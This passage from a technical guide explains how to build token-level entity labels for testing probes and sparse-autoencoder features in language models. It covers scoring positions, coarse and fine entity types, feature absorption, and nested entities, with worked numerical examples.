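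ToMMeR and EMBER perform similarly on the full task. With trained classifiers for types, ToMMeR scored between 84.8 and 86.8 on CoNLL-2003 using three Llama models, and EMBER scored 85.1 using GPT-2 XL. Morand and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, which has no look-ahead limit because its attention runs in both directions. It scored higher than the Llama models on OntoNotes (85.4 against at most 81.7) but lower than the best of them on GENIA, a biomedical corpus (67.8 against 70.1). The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and training data, but it suggests that the look-ahead limit is not the main obstacle once a probe can use the next token.

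A span detector that works on existing text may fail on text the model generates. Popovič and Färber had GPT-2 XL continue 50 CoNLL texts and annotated the results by hand. EMBER found and correctly typed 79% of the names in the original texts and 65% of those in the continuations. Its type predictions were just as accurate on both, so the drop came entirely from detecting spans from attention weights. Training the span detector on generated text reduced the difference in recall to less than two points. A detector meant to monitor a model's output therefore needs to be evaluated on generated text as well.

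### When only part of a span deserves the label

Copying a span's label to all its tokens assumes that the label is true of each one. This holds for "this token is part of a name" but may not hold for other properties. In *born in 2002*, the earlier example from the hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues, if the year is wrong, *born* and *in* are also labeled 1, although the model wrote them before making the mistake. Another of their spans reads *elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946*. The academy exists, so if the claim is false, the error lies in the relation between the person, the academy and the date rather than in the academy's name.

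Obeso and colleagues deal with this by combining two losses:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The first sum runs over tokens, with label yᵢ, predicted probability pᵢ and weight wᵢ. The second sum runs over annotated spans and uses only the highest token probability in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token term gives the probe many examples to learn from at first. Later, the span-max term lets it focus on the most informative token in each span.

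Suppose the tokenizer splits the span into *born*, *in*, *20* and *02*, and the probe gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is wrong, the unweighted token losses add up to 6.32, nearly all of it from the first three tokens. The span-max loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the date is right, the span-max loss is 2.30, because a single high score is a mistake. To keep the span-max loss low, the probe has to give at least one token of a false span a high score and every token of a true span a low score.

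When ω reaches 1, the token term drops out of the loss, and tokens outside the annotated spans no longer affect training. This does little harm if the probe only has to rank known spans, which is how Obeso and colleagues evaluate theirs. A probe that has to find names in running text still needs negative examples from outside the spans, so ω should stay below 1.

Taking the maximum favours long spans. If each token of a true span independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 23% for a five-token span and 49% for a 13-token span, the median and 90th-percentile lengths in one dataset. Training with the span-max loss reduces these accidental peaks, but SAE features aren't trained with it, so a feature's maximum over a name is comparable only with its maximum over other spans of the same length.

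Some evidence suggests that the relevant signals concentrate in a few tokens. Obeso and colleagues cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues (2025) that hallucination signals are strongest at particular informative tokens, and EMBER's success at predicting types from the last token alone is consistent with this. But these results concern truth and type, which often depend on the complete name. It can be clear from the first token that a name has begun, so a feature for entity status in general has less reason to be concentrated at the end.

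### Labeling the link to the previous token

The localization probe of Prasad and colleagues predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, so *York* is labeled 1 whether or not *Film* follows. The labels for the running example, given in the first section, are 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. They match the "inside" signal from the section on encodings, so the same warning about continuation pieces applies.

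Under this label, *Lloyds* gets a 0 because it doesn't belong to the same entity as *Barclays*, which keeps the two adjacent company names separate. But each name is a single token with no link on either side, so it gets the same label as *sold*. Joining linked tokens therefore recovers only *Bank of England*, one of the three names, for a span-level F1 of 0.50. The whole-span signal merges *Barclays Lloyds* into one name and scores 0.40.

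The result depends on how the tokenizer splits names. If it splits *Barclays* into *Bar* and *clays*, the second piece gets a 1 and the name becomes recoverable, which raises F1 to 0.80. If it also splits *Lloyds*, F1 is 1.00. A researcher using this label could therefore conclude that a model represents rare names better than common ones just because rare names have more tokens. The whole-span signal stays at 0.40 in both cases.

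This is less of a concern for Prasad and colleagues, because the checkable claims they look for usually take up several tokens. Their probe, a small four-layer transformer, can also combine activations from many tokens. The probe is practical for finding claims, but its success doesn't show that the link is linearly available at each token.

EMBER already included a classifier for a similar question, using attention weights between neighbouring tokens. With GPT-2 XL, its F1 for individual links was 97.6 on CoNLL-2003 and 91.6 on OntoNotes. Yet the complete system did worse with links than with whole spans, as the earlier table shows, partly because a single wrong link makes the whole name wrong. A four-token name needs three correct links and a correct break on either side. If each of these five decisions is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of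 the time.

### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two features better distinguishes names from ordinary phrases. Feature A activates most strongly at the ends of names and weakly in text about business. Feature B activates throughout names and also on the word *town*. The table gives invented activations for two names and two other phrases, with one token per word.

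| Span | Name? | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank of England* | yes | 0, 0, 9 | 5, 5, 5 |
| *New York Times* | yes | 0, 3, 8 | 6, 5, 4 |
| *rise in profits* | no | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| *edge of town* | no | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 7 |

Each scoring rule turns the three activations into one number per span. The AUROC then compares the four name–phrase pairs, with ties counting half.

| Scoring rule | Feature A | Feature B | Better feature |
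|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.25 | 1.00 | B |
| Last token | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |

With the mean, feature A's activations of 0, 0 and 9 on *Bank of England* average 3, which is less than the 4 it gives every token of *rise in profits*. With the maximum, feature B's single peak on *town* exceeds all its activations on the names. Depending on the rule, either feature can look perfect while the other looks no better than chance. A researcher who tried all four rules and reported the best result for each feature would give both an AUROC of 1.00.

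Plotting each feature's average activation by position in the name is therefore useful before reducing the activations to a single score. The plot would show that A rises towards the end of the name and B is roughly flat, so the two features support different hypotheses.

### A rule for choosing

The researcher should derive the position from the hypothesis before looking at any scores:

| Hypothesis | Tokens to score |
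|---|---|
| The feature is active throughout names | Every token, with separate results for first and later tokens |
| It represents the type of an entity, or which entity it is | The last token |
| It marks the ends of names, or one-token names | The last token and the one after it, with the repeated sentence as a check |
| It is active somewhere in a name, but the position is unknown | The maximum, compared with other spans of the same length |

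If the hypothesis doesn't specify which position to score, the researcher can choose one using one set of documents and report the score on another. For a feature that should distinguish names from other text, scoring every token is the best default because it reveals activity in the wrong part of a span. Averaging across the span is more useful for building one vector per name than for detecting features, since it can hide a strong response at one token.

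## Choosing entity types: coarse or fine

A coarse "person" signal marks every person's name, while a finer signal might mark only athletes or only politicians. A feature can match one of these signals closely and another hardly at all, so the choice of types affects which features a study finds. Existing annotation schemes range from four types to more than ten thousand.

### The main inventories

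CoNLL-2003 has four entity types, and OntoNotes has eighteen. The OntoNotes manual, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, lists eleven types for names, including those of buildings, laws and languages, and seven for values, such as dates and measurements.

*Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of 491,700 hand-labeled entities from Wikipedia with two levels of types. The 8 coarse types are person, location, organisation, art, building, product, event and miscellaneous. The 66 fine types include scholars (under person) and music (under art). The dataset leaves out dates and numbers.

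Choi, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing*, replaced the fixed list of types with free-form phrases like *skyscraper*, *songwriter* and *criminal*, and an entity can have several. *Dense Retrieval as Indirect Supervision for Large-space Decision Making* (2023) counts 10,331 types in the 2018 dataset: 9 coarse (such as *person*), 121 fine (such as *engineer*) and 10,201 ultra-fine (such as *flight engineer*). The dataset also labels pronouns (*he* can be a *leader* or an *official* if the sentence implies it), so a signal built from these labels isn't limited to names.

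The next table shows the labels for two words in *Yesterday it rained in England*.

| Scheme | Types | *Yesterday* | *England* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | none | location |
| OntoNotes | 18 | date | geopolitical entity (GPE) |
| Few-NERD | 8 coarse, 66 fine | none | location (coarse), GPE (fine) |

OntoNotes also has a "location" type, but it covers only places that aren't countries, states or cities, such as mountain ranges and bodies of water. Suppose a text has 900 tokens in GPE names and 100 in location names. A feature that is active on exactly those 1,000 tokens has a precision of 0.10 against the location signal and 1.00 against a signal that combines the two types.

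Researchers can merge fine labels later, but splitting coarse ones requires new annotation. For example, neither OntoNotes nor Few-NERD has a type for countries alone. Few-NERD (Ding et al.) groups countries, states and cities together because annotators found them hard to distinguish from context.

Rare types also appear more often in Few-NERD than in ordinary text, because its developers used lists of known names to find 1,000 paragraphs for each fine type. This makes it good for estimating recall on rare types, but precision will usually be lower in ordinary text, where those types are rarer.

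### Residual types

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, who introduced CoNLL-2003, call its miscellaneous type, MISC, very diverse. It includes both nationalities and events, while OntoNotes gives each its own type.

If 60 of a text's 100 MISC tokens are nationality words, a perfect nationality feature has a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 against MISC. A linear probe can score higher by adding up separate directions for nationalities, events, and so on. A high probe score for MISC is therefore poor evidence that the model has a single representation of "miscellaneous names".

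Few-NERD has residual types at the fine level, such as one for people who fit none of the listed occupations. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as a tagger, the residual type had the lowest F1 within almost every coarse type. Residual types are usually best left out of comparisons between types, but they should stay in an "any entity" signal, since labelling their tokens 0 would penalise a feature for correctly responding to names.

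### Building signals from a hierarchy

Two levels of types allow three kinds of signal. Let s_c(t) be 1 if token t is in an entity of fine type c, and 0 otherwise.

- **Fine:** score the feature against s_c(t) on all tokens.
- **Coarse:** score it against the union of the fine types, s_p(t) = max s_c(t), where the maximum is over all fine types c under the coarse type p.
- **Fine within coarse:** score it against s_c(t), but only on tokens where s_p(t) = 1.

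Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 tokens in people's names, and 200 of those are in athletes' names. An athlete feature is active on 180 of the athlete tokens, 10 of the other person tokens and 10 tokens outside people's names. A person feature is active on 190 of the athlete tokens, 760 of the other person tokens and 50 tokens outside people's names.

| Signal and tokens scored | Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
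|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, all tokens | Athlete | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Person, all tokens | Person | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Athlete, all tokens | Athlete | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Athlete, all tokens | Person | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Athlete, person tokens only | Athlete | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Athlete, person tokens only | Person | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

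A researcher with only CoNLL-2003 labels would see that the athlete feature has an F1 of 0.32 against "person" and might discard it, overlooking its high precision, which suggests the feature detects a narrower type.

AUROC has the opposite problem. Over all tokens, the person feature scores 0.93 against the athlete signal, almost as high as the athlete feature's 0.95, because most tokens labeled 0 are outside people's names, where both features are nearly always inactive. When the comparison is restricted to tokens in people's names, the person feature falls to chance. A claim that a feature represents athletes in particular should therefore rest on the within-coarse score.

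### How well SAE units separate types

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* measures how differently a unit behaves on different types. Fereidouni and colleagues used Few-NERD labels, in four classes, to compare ordinary neurons in the final layer of Gemma-2-2B with SAE units trained on the same layer. For each unit, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on class i, and let M be the average of the k distributions. The unit's separability is

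D = √(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the unit has the same activation distribution for every class and 1 if no two classes produce the same activation. The layer's score is the average over its units.

| Gemma-2-2B, final layer | Average active units | Separability |
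|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons | – | 0.308 |
| SAE with about 16,000 units | 116 | 0.581 |
| SAE with about 16,000 units | 285 | 0.511 |
| SAE with about 65,000 units | 93 | 0.621 |
| SAE with about 65,000 units | 197 | 0.537 |

The increase was even larger in a version of DeepSeek-R1, from 0.325 to 0.698. However, a scoring rule may account for part of these increases. If a unit is active on only one class, the researchers set its separability to 1, no matter how rarely it is active. For a unit that is active on 1% of person tokens and inactive on all other tokens, the formula gives 0.05 if inactive tokens are counted as zeros, but the rule gives 1. The rule mainly raises the scores of SAEs, especially the sparser ones, because SAE units are inactive most of the time, while ordinary neurons almost never are.

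Under this rule, a unit can also score high without covering a whole type. A unit that responds only to athletes gets a perfect score for separating people from the other classes, even if it misses 80% of people.

The researchers' implementation notes specify a token position only for the interventions, which act on the token where the model outputs its class label. If the separability scores come from the same position, they describe how the model represents its answer, which may differ from how it represents the name. The notes also don't specify whether ordinary words make up one of the four classes. If they do, capitalization could explain some of the separation.

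The interventions give more direct evidence that the units affect the model's answers. They weakened each activation in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from a chosen class. In the larger SAE with 93 active units, accuracy fell by 0.54 on the chosen class and by 0.03 on the others. The same method applied to ordinary neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.09 and 0.01, so the SAE units allowed much more selective control over the answer.

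### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several specific units where a smaller one has a single general unit, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE with one unit for tokens starting with a lowercase *l* and another for those starting with an uppercase *L*. Splitting is easy to deal with if the specific units together cover the general property. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the best unit, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter *L*, the probe's score jumped when they added the second unit.

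They also identified a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a general unit does not activate on certain cases because a more specific unit has taken over its role. One unit seemed to detect tokens starting with *s*, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on *short*. A unit for the word *short* activated instead and also supplied the "starts with S" information. When the researchers removed that component from the *short* unit, disabling the unit no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

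The sparsity penalty used to train SAEs encourages absorption whenever one property implies another, as being an athlete implies being a person. Suppose the model represents an athlete as p + a, where p ("person") and a ("athlete") are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs both units active, with strengths adding up to 2. If the athlete unit's direction changes to (p + a)/√2, that unit alone can reproduce the activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The person unit then has to be inactive on athletes, because otherwise p would be counted twice.

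In the 10,000-token example, the person feature would then not fire on any of the 200 athlete tokens. Its precision would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, but its recall would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. Within people's names, its AUROC for athletes would drop from 0.50 to 0.025. An AUROC far below chance is a useful sign of absorption, because a feature that didn't distinguish athletes from other people would score 0.50.

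Absorption can also affect single names. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a hypothetical unit for US cities that does not activate on *New York* or *Detroit* because each has its own unit. If a general unit repeatedly misses the same few names, a researcher can check whether a linear probe on the original activations still classifies them correctly. If it does, the model contains the type information, but the SAE has split it across units.

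Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter units with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones had the reverse. No SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Low recall for "person" or "location" in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model itself lacks a general representation of the type.

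Using a smaller SAE does not solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* shows that if an SAE has too few units, each one tends to mix in parts of other, correlated properties. The paper reports some mixing at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 units, with the most in the small SAEs. A small SAE may have a more general person unit, but that unit is also more likely to include other properties.

### Do SAEs learn hierarchies of types?

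Some evidence suggests that models represent related types similarly. Ding and colleagues compared BERT's activations for 100 names of each fine type and found that types under the same coarse type were usually more alike than types under different ones. But they had already fine-tuned BERT on Few-NERD, so the original model may have had less of this structure.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues built a hierarchy into the SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). Each general unit has a group of 16 or 64 specific units, which can be active only when the general unit is. They trained it on activations from Gemma 2 2B and found less absorption on the first-letter task than in a standard SAE.

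The design forces a general unit to be active whenever one of its specific units is, so seeing them active together doesn't show that the hierarchy is meaningful. The evidence for that is mostly examples. One general unit responds to marriage and has specific units for engagement and divorce. Another represents the Bay Area and has a specific unit for Stanford. An SAE's hierarchy can therefore follow topics or geography, whereas an annotation scheme follows types and would label Stanford an organisation and the Bay Area a location.

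Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six kinds of SAE on image data, including the one from Muchane and colleagues. For the other five, they inferred the hierarchy from how often one unit was active when another was. Most of the hierarchies they found had only two levels. The main exception was a Matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts each have to reconstruct the activations. It had 1,147 units at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 in a standard SAE.

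In the SAE with the built-in hierarchy, the specific units were almost never more specific than the general ones by the researchers' measure. Absorption was also common, including a "soft" form in which the general unit stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but still had the soft form. *Feature Hedging* describes another problem with Matryoshka SAEs: their small inner parts mix correlated properties, just as small SAEs do.

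Language models may behave differently from image models, but one measure that Grandien and colleagues use is easy to apply to text. It is the share of tokens activating the specific unit that also activate the general unit. For the athlete and person features, a share near 1 would be consistent with a hierarchy, while a share near 0 would suggest absorption. To detect the soft form of absorption, a researcher can check whether the person feature gets weaker as the athlete feature gets stronger.

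### Few examples or mixed content

Fine types are harder to study because there are fewer examples of each. The CoNLL-2003 test set has 5,648 entities, an average of about 1,400 for each of its four types. If the same entities were divided equally among 66 types, there would be about 86 of each. An estimated recall of 0.80 would then have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a type with 1,400 examples. With 10 examples, the margin would be about 25 points.

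More data doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of BERT tagger on three corpora and got F1 scores of 91.3 on CoNLL-2003, 89.1 on OntoNotes and 67.1 on Few-NERD. Few-NERD has fourteen times as many entities as CoNLL-2003, so too little data is unlikely to explain its low score. The texts also differ, but fine types are probably harder to tell apart. The number of examples of a type was also a poor predictor of how well the tagger did on it. For example, it did very well on works of art, although they are a small part of the dataset.

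Coarse types provide more examples, but the mix of entities within each type depends on the text. If 600 of the 1,000 person tokens in a political news corpus refer to politicians, a feature that detects politicians perfectly has an F1 of 0.75 against "person". It could easily be mistaken for a slightly unreliable person feature, but its score would drop sharply on sports news, where few of the people mentioned are politicians.

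A good compromise is to use coarse types to find features and fine types to check them. After choosing a feature with the "person" signal, the researcher calculates its recall separately for athletes, politicians, scholars and so on. A person feature should have similar recall on all of them, while a politician feature will have high recall only on politicians. A few dozen examples per fine type will often be enough, because the check only has to distinguish high recall from low.

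The same split between coarse and fine labels can help with training probes. *Enhancing Low-resource Fine-grained Named Entity Recognition by Leveraging Coarse-grained Datasets* (2023) combines small samples of Few-NERD (as few as 10 examples per type) with the much larger sets of coarse labels in CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. A researcher could use all the data to train one probe to find people, and the smaller set to train another to distinguish athletes from other people. Clustering the activations before assigning any labels, as Dalvi and colleagues did with BERT, avoids having to choose types in advance.

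### Comparing types with each other

Comparing one type of name with another also makes capitalization much less of a problem. Suppose 90% of the tokens in people's names, 90% of those in place names and 2% of other tokens are capitalized. A feature that responds only to capital letters then has an AUROC of 0.94 for distinguishing people's names from other tokens, but 0.50 for distinguishing them from place names.

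Entity types need to be chosen carefully because capitalization alone can partly separate some of them. Organisations and titles of works often contain lowercase words like *of*. If 98% of person tokens but only 80% of organisation tokens have a capital letter, the capital-letter feature separates the two types with an AUROC of 0.59. OntoNotes value types cause a bigger imbalance because many dates and numbers are lowercase or have no letters. If only 40% of date tokens had capitals, the AUROC for people against dates would be 0.79. Scoring only capitalized tokens removes any remaining difference in capitalization, but it ignores words like *of*.

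Entity types also differ in spelling in other ways, so a probe might distinguish *Nancy* from *England* just by recognising typical first names. Comparing types also can't show whether a feature is specific to names. A feature that perfectly separates athletes from politicians might also be active on *goal* and *stadium*, in which case it represents sport. Checking this requires scoring the feature on ordinary words too.

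## Handling nested and overlapping entities

*England* in *Bank of England* is the name of a place inside the name of an organisation. In the examples so far, it has only the organisation label, as it normally would in CoNLL-2003. Adding a place label wouldn't change an "any entity" signal, because *England* already gets a 1. It would change a "place" signal from 0 to 1 on *England*, so a place feature that is active there would count as right instead of wrong.

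### How entities can overlap

Two entities are nested when one lies inside the other, as *England* does in *Bank of England*. They overlap when they share words but neither contains the other. *An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER* (Dai et al., 2020) gives the example *muscle pain and fatigue*, in which two symptoms, muscle pain and muscle fatigue, share the word *muscle*.

An entity is discontinuous when other words interrupt it. *Recognising Nested Named Entities in Biomedical Text* (Alex, Haddow and Grover, 2007) mentions *human interleukin-2 and -4*, where the name of the second protein, human interleukin-4, has a gap in the middle. A single span can also have two types, which *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) treats as an extreme case of nesting.

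### How common nesting is

*Nested Named Entity Recognition as Single-Pass Sequence Labeling* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and colleagues, 2025) reports how many entities lie inside others in three English corpora: ACE 2005 (mainly news), GENIA (biomedical abstracts) and NNE (*Wall Street Journal* articles).

| Corpus | Entity types | Not inside another | Inside one other | Inside two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
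| ACE 2005 | 7 | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| GENIA | 5 | 90% | 9% | under 1% |
| NNE | 114 | 36% | 43% | 21% |

These shares depend heavily on what the annotators marked. The GENIA row uses a reduced list of types. With a fuller list, Alex and colleagues found that 18.6% of GENIA's entities lie inside another entity. *NNE* (Ringland, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports 58% of 279,795 mentions for its own corpus, slightly below the table's figure. Its annotators also labelled the parts of entities, such as *40* and *miles* in *40 miles*. Numbers, personal names and units make up about half of the spans at the second level of nesting.

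ACE marks descriptions as well as names, so *the US* counts as nested in *president of the US*. Ringland and colleagues say that ACE marks nested entities only inside descriptions, but *Neural Architectures for Nested NER through Linearization* (Straková, Straka and Hajič, 2019) quotes an ACE 2004 example with *Florida* marked inside *The Florida Supreme Court*. It is therefore worth checking the release before relying on ACE for names like *Bank of England*.

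*Recognizing Nested Entities from Flat Supervision* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the most useful figure for how common nested entities are among ordinary names in news. The team hired three experts to add the missing nested entities to the CoNLL-2003 test set under the original guidelines. Nested entities made up 7.9% of all entities and appeared in 11.3% of the sentences.

### Corpora and taggers that leave nested entities out

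CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes are flat, meaning their annotated entities never overlap. Zhu and colleagues explain that early corpus designers kept only the outermost entities because they thought of entities as small chunks that simple sequence models could find. Most taggers also output only non-overlapping spans, including spaCy's *EntityRecognizer* and any tagger that gives each token a single BIO label.

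Explosion describes a workaround: training a separate recogniser for each type and writing a component that combines their output. spaCy's span categoriser can output nested entities directly, but it doesn't always find them. Moncla and Zeghidi trained one on their encyclopedia entries, and it found 16% of the place phrases that contain a shorter entity, such as *ville d'Espagne* ("town in Spain"). CamemBERT found about 90% of them.

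Ringland and colleagues measured how much a flat tagger misses on NNE. Recall was 38% for a tagger trained on the outermost entities and 62% for one trained on the innermost. Combining their outputs raised recall to 86%, with a precision of 92%.

### Turning nested spans into token values

The next table applies six methods to *Bank of England*. A slash separates two signals, and a plus sign joins two labels into one.

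| Method | *Bank* | *of* | *England* | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost only | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | The place |
| Innermost only | O | O | B-LOC | The organisation |
| One layer per depth | B-ORG / O | I-ORG / O | I-ORG / B-LOC | Nothing, but it splits each type across layers |
| One binary signal per type (ORG / LOC) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | Boundaries, and nesting within a type |
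| Joined labels | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG+B-LOC | Nothing, but each label has fewer examples |
| Depth count | 1 | 1 | 2 | Types and boundaries |

**Innermost only** removes *Bank of England* altogether. Writing inner labels over outer ones instead produces ORG ORG LOC, which shortens the organisation to *Bank of*.

**Layers** can be numbered from the outside or the inside. The table numbers them from the outside, so *England* is in the second layer in *Bank of England* but in the first in *rain in England*. Numbering from the inside puts *England* in the first layer both times, but it puts *Bank of England* in the second layer and *Barclays* in the first. Either way, a feature that covers every place or every organisation will not match any single layer. Merging the layers separately for each type solves this and gives the binary signals in the fourth row.

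**Binary signals per type** can mark *England* as both a place and part of an organisation. They can't separate an entity from a larger one of the same type that contains it, and this kind of nesting is common in some text. In Alex and colleagues' list of the ten most frequent kinds of nesting in GENIA, about a third of the cases have an entity inside another of the same type, such as a protein within a protein. The binary signal still correctly marks every token that belongs to a protein name, but you can't rebuild the two spans from it.

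**Joined labels** combine all of a token's entity labels into one. Straková and colleagues order the entities by where they start, putting the longer one first if two start together. Alex and colleagues go from the innermost layer outwards and write an O for each empty layer. Two layers of BIO labels with T types allow up to (2T + 1)² combinations, which is 81 for the CoNLL-2003 types and 1,369 for spaCy's eighteen. Most never occur, but a linear probe still treats *England* in *rain in England* and in *Bank of England* as unrelated classes.

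Taggers perform about equally well with the methods that keep all the entities. On GENIA, Alex and colleagues got an F1 of 67.6 with layers built from the innermost entities outward, 67.8 with joined labels and 67.9 with one tagger per type. Training on only the innermost entities gave 64.6, and training on only the outermost gave 62.7. Moncla and Zeghidi compared joined labels with independent binary outputs for each type. Joined labels gave 90.1% precision and 92.0% recall, while binary outputs gave 89.8% and 92.7%. Tagger performance is no reason to avoid binary signals, which are simpler to match with a feature.

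**A depth count** is useful only for hypotheses about nesting, and even then it is easy to misread. In the ten-token Bank of England sentence, the count is 0 0 1 1 2 0 1 1 0 0. An ordinary entity feature that is active on exactly the five name tokens has a correlation of 0.90 with this count, although it contains no information about depth. Comparing depths only among tokens inside names removes this problem. Entity type can still confound the comparison, since 37% of third-level spans in NNE are numbers.

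Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues turn the nested entities into a tree and give each word a label based on what it shares with the next word. One part of the label counts the entities that contain both words, plus one for the sentence. In *Bank of England sold*, *Bank* and *of* each get a 2, and *England* gets a 1 because *sold* is outside the organisation. These labels work well for taggers that read the whole sentence, with F1 scores of about 85 on ACE 2005. They are a poor target for a left-to-right model because its activations at *England* don't depend on *sold*.

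Overlapping and discontinuous entities rarely matter for names in news, but Dai and colleagues found that about 10% of the entities in three medical corpora are discontinuous. The phrase *muscle pain and fatigue* contains two overlapping symptoms, *muscle pain* and *muscle fatigue*. A binary symptom signal for it is 1 1 0 1, which marks the right tokens but doesn't show which ones belong together. To train a flat tagger, they replaced each discontinuous entity with the shortest span that covers it and merged overlapping entities, which gives 1 1 1 1. In their corpus of patients' posts, the average discontinuous entity has 3.5 words and a gap of 3.3 words, so filling the gap makes nearly half of the marked words wrong.

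### Flattening scored spans

A span-based tagger may give high scores to several overlapping candidates. The usual way to get flat output is a greedy rule:

1. Sort the candidates by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Accept a candidate if it overlaps none of those already accepted.
3. Otherwise reject it, and continue to the end of the list.

*GLiNER* (2023), a tagger that can search for any entity type the user names, applies this rule to spans that score above 0.5. Its nested mode accepts a span that lies completely inside another and rejects only partial overlaps. spaCy has a filter that prefers the longest span, according to its documentation, as quoted by AP-HP, the Paris hospital group. The next table compares the three rules on invented scores.

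| Candidate | Score | Greedy by score | Longest first | Nested mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *England* (LOC) | 0.95 | accept | reject | accept |
| *Bank of England* (ORG) | 0.90 | reject | accept | accept |
| *Bank* (ORG) | 0.60 | accept | reject | accept |

The greedy rule rejects the correct organisation, *Bank of England*, which scored 0.90, because it overlaps the higher-scoring *England*. It then accepts the much weaker candidate *Bank*, so the organisation signal for the three tokens becomes 1 0 0. If *England* had scored 0.85, the rule would have accepted *Bank of England* first and rejected the rest, for a signal of 1 1 1. A small change in one score can change the labels of several tokens.

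Greedy output therefore mixes outermost and innermost entities, depending on the scores, which makes it worse for scoring features than a consistent rule. Flattening also lowers recall, as it did for ToMMeR. If the tagger's raw candidates are available, it is better to save them with their scores and build the token signals from those that score above a threshold.

### How outermost-only labels distort a feature's score

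Suppose a 1,000-token text has 40 tokens in standalone place names and 10 in place names nested inside organisations' names. Feature A responds to places in general. It is active on 36 of the 40 standalone tokens, 9 of the 10 nested ones, and 5 tokens outside any name. Feature B is active on the same tokens as Feature A, except the 9 nested ones.

With outermost-only labels, the 9 nested tokens count as false positives for feature A, so its precision is 36/50 = 0.72. With nested labels, they count as true positives, and its precision is 45/50 = 0.90.

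| Labels | Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost only | A | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Outermost only | B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| All nested entities | A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All nested entities | B | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Outermost, with other names ignored | A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Outermost, with other names ignored | B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The ranking reverses, so a researcher with a flat corpus would choose feature B and might conclude that the model represents places only when they stand alone. The last two rows exclude tokens inside names of other types. The features then tie, because they differ only on the excluded tokens.

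Flat labels also affect training. Zhu and colleagues removed the nested entities from the ACE 2005 training data and trained a span-based tagger with every unlabelled span as a negative example. Its F1 on the nested entities was 11.1. When they kept only a random 1% of the spans inside labelled entities as negatives and left out the rest, F1 rose to 54.2. With the nested labels restored, it was 85.6. Leaving the spans out did not harm the tagger on the remaining entities, where F1 went from 84.5 to 86.7. A linear probe trained on flat labels may likewise learn to give *England* a low "place" score after *Bank of*.

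The same method was less successful on CoNLL-2003, where F1 on nested entities reached only 33.2 even after Zhu and colleagues corrected two common mistakes. The tagger had marked surnames inside full names as separate people, and had labelled cities inside team names as organisations because sports news often uses a city's name alone to refer to its team.

Rozhkov and Loukachevitch (2026), in *Learning Nested Named Entity Recognition from Flat Annotations*, tried to recover nested labels by string matching. If *England* was labeled elsewhere in the corpus, they added the same label to it inside *Bank of England*. On a Russian news corpus with 29 entity types, this raised a tagger's F1 on nested entities from 3.8 to 21.4. Their best combination of methods reached 26.4, which closed 40% of the gap between training on flat labels and training on the real nested ones.

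String matching therefore can't replace nested annotation, but it is an easy way to find tokens that need special handling. Researchers can check the matches by hand or set them to IGNORE. The search misses names that never occur alone. Zhu and colleagues give the example of *NY* and *LA*, which appear in CoNLL-2003 only inside longer names.

### What a left-to-right model can represent

In *New York University*, the place name comes before *University*, so the activations on *New York* can't depend on *University*. A place feature that is active on *New York* in *she moved to New York* must therefore also be active on those tokens in *she moved to New York University*. If only the outermost entity is labeled, the second activation counts as an error, which no feature could avoid without also missing the place in the first sentence.

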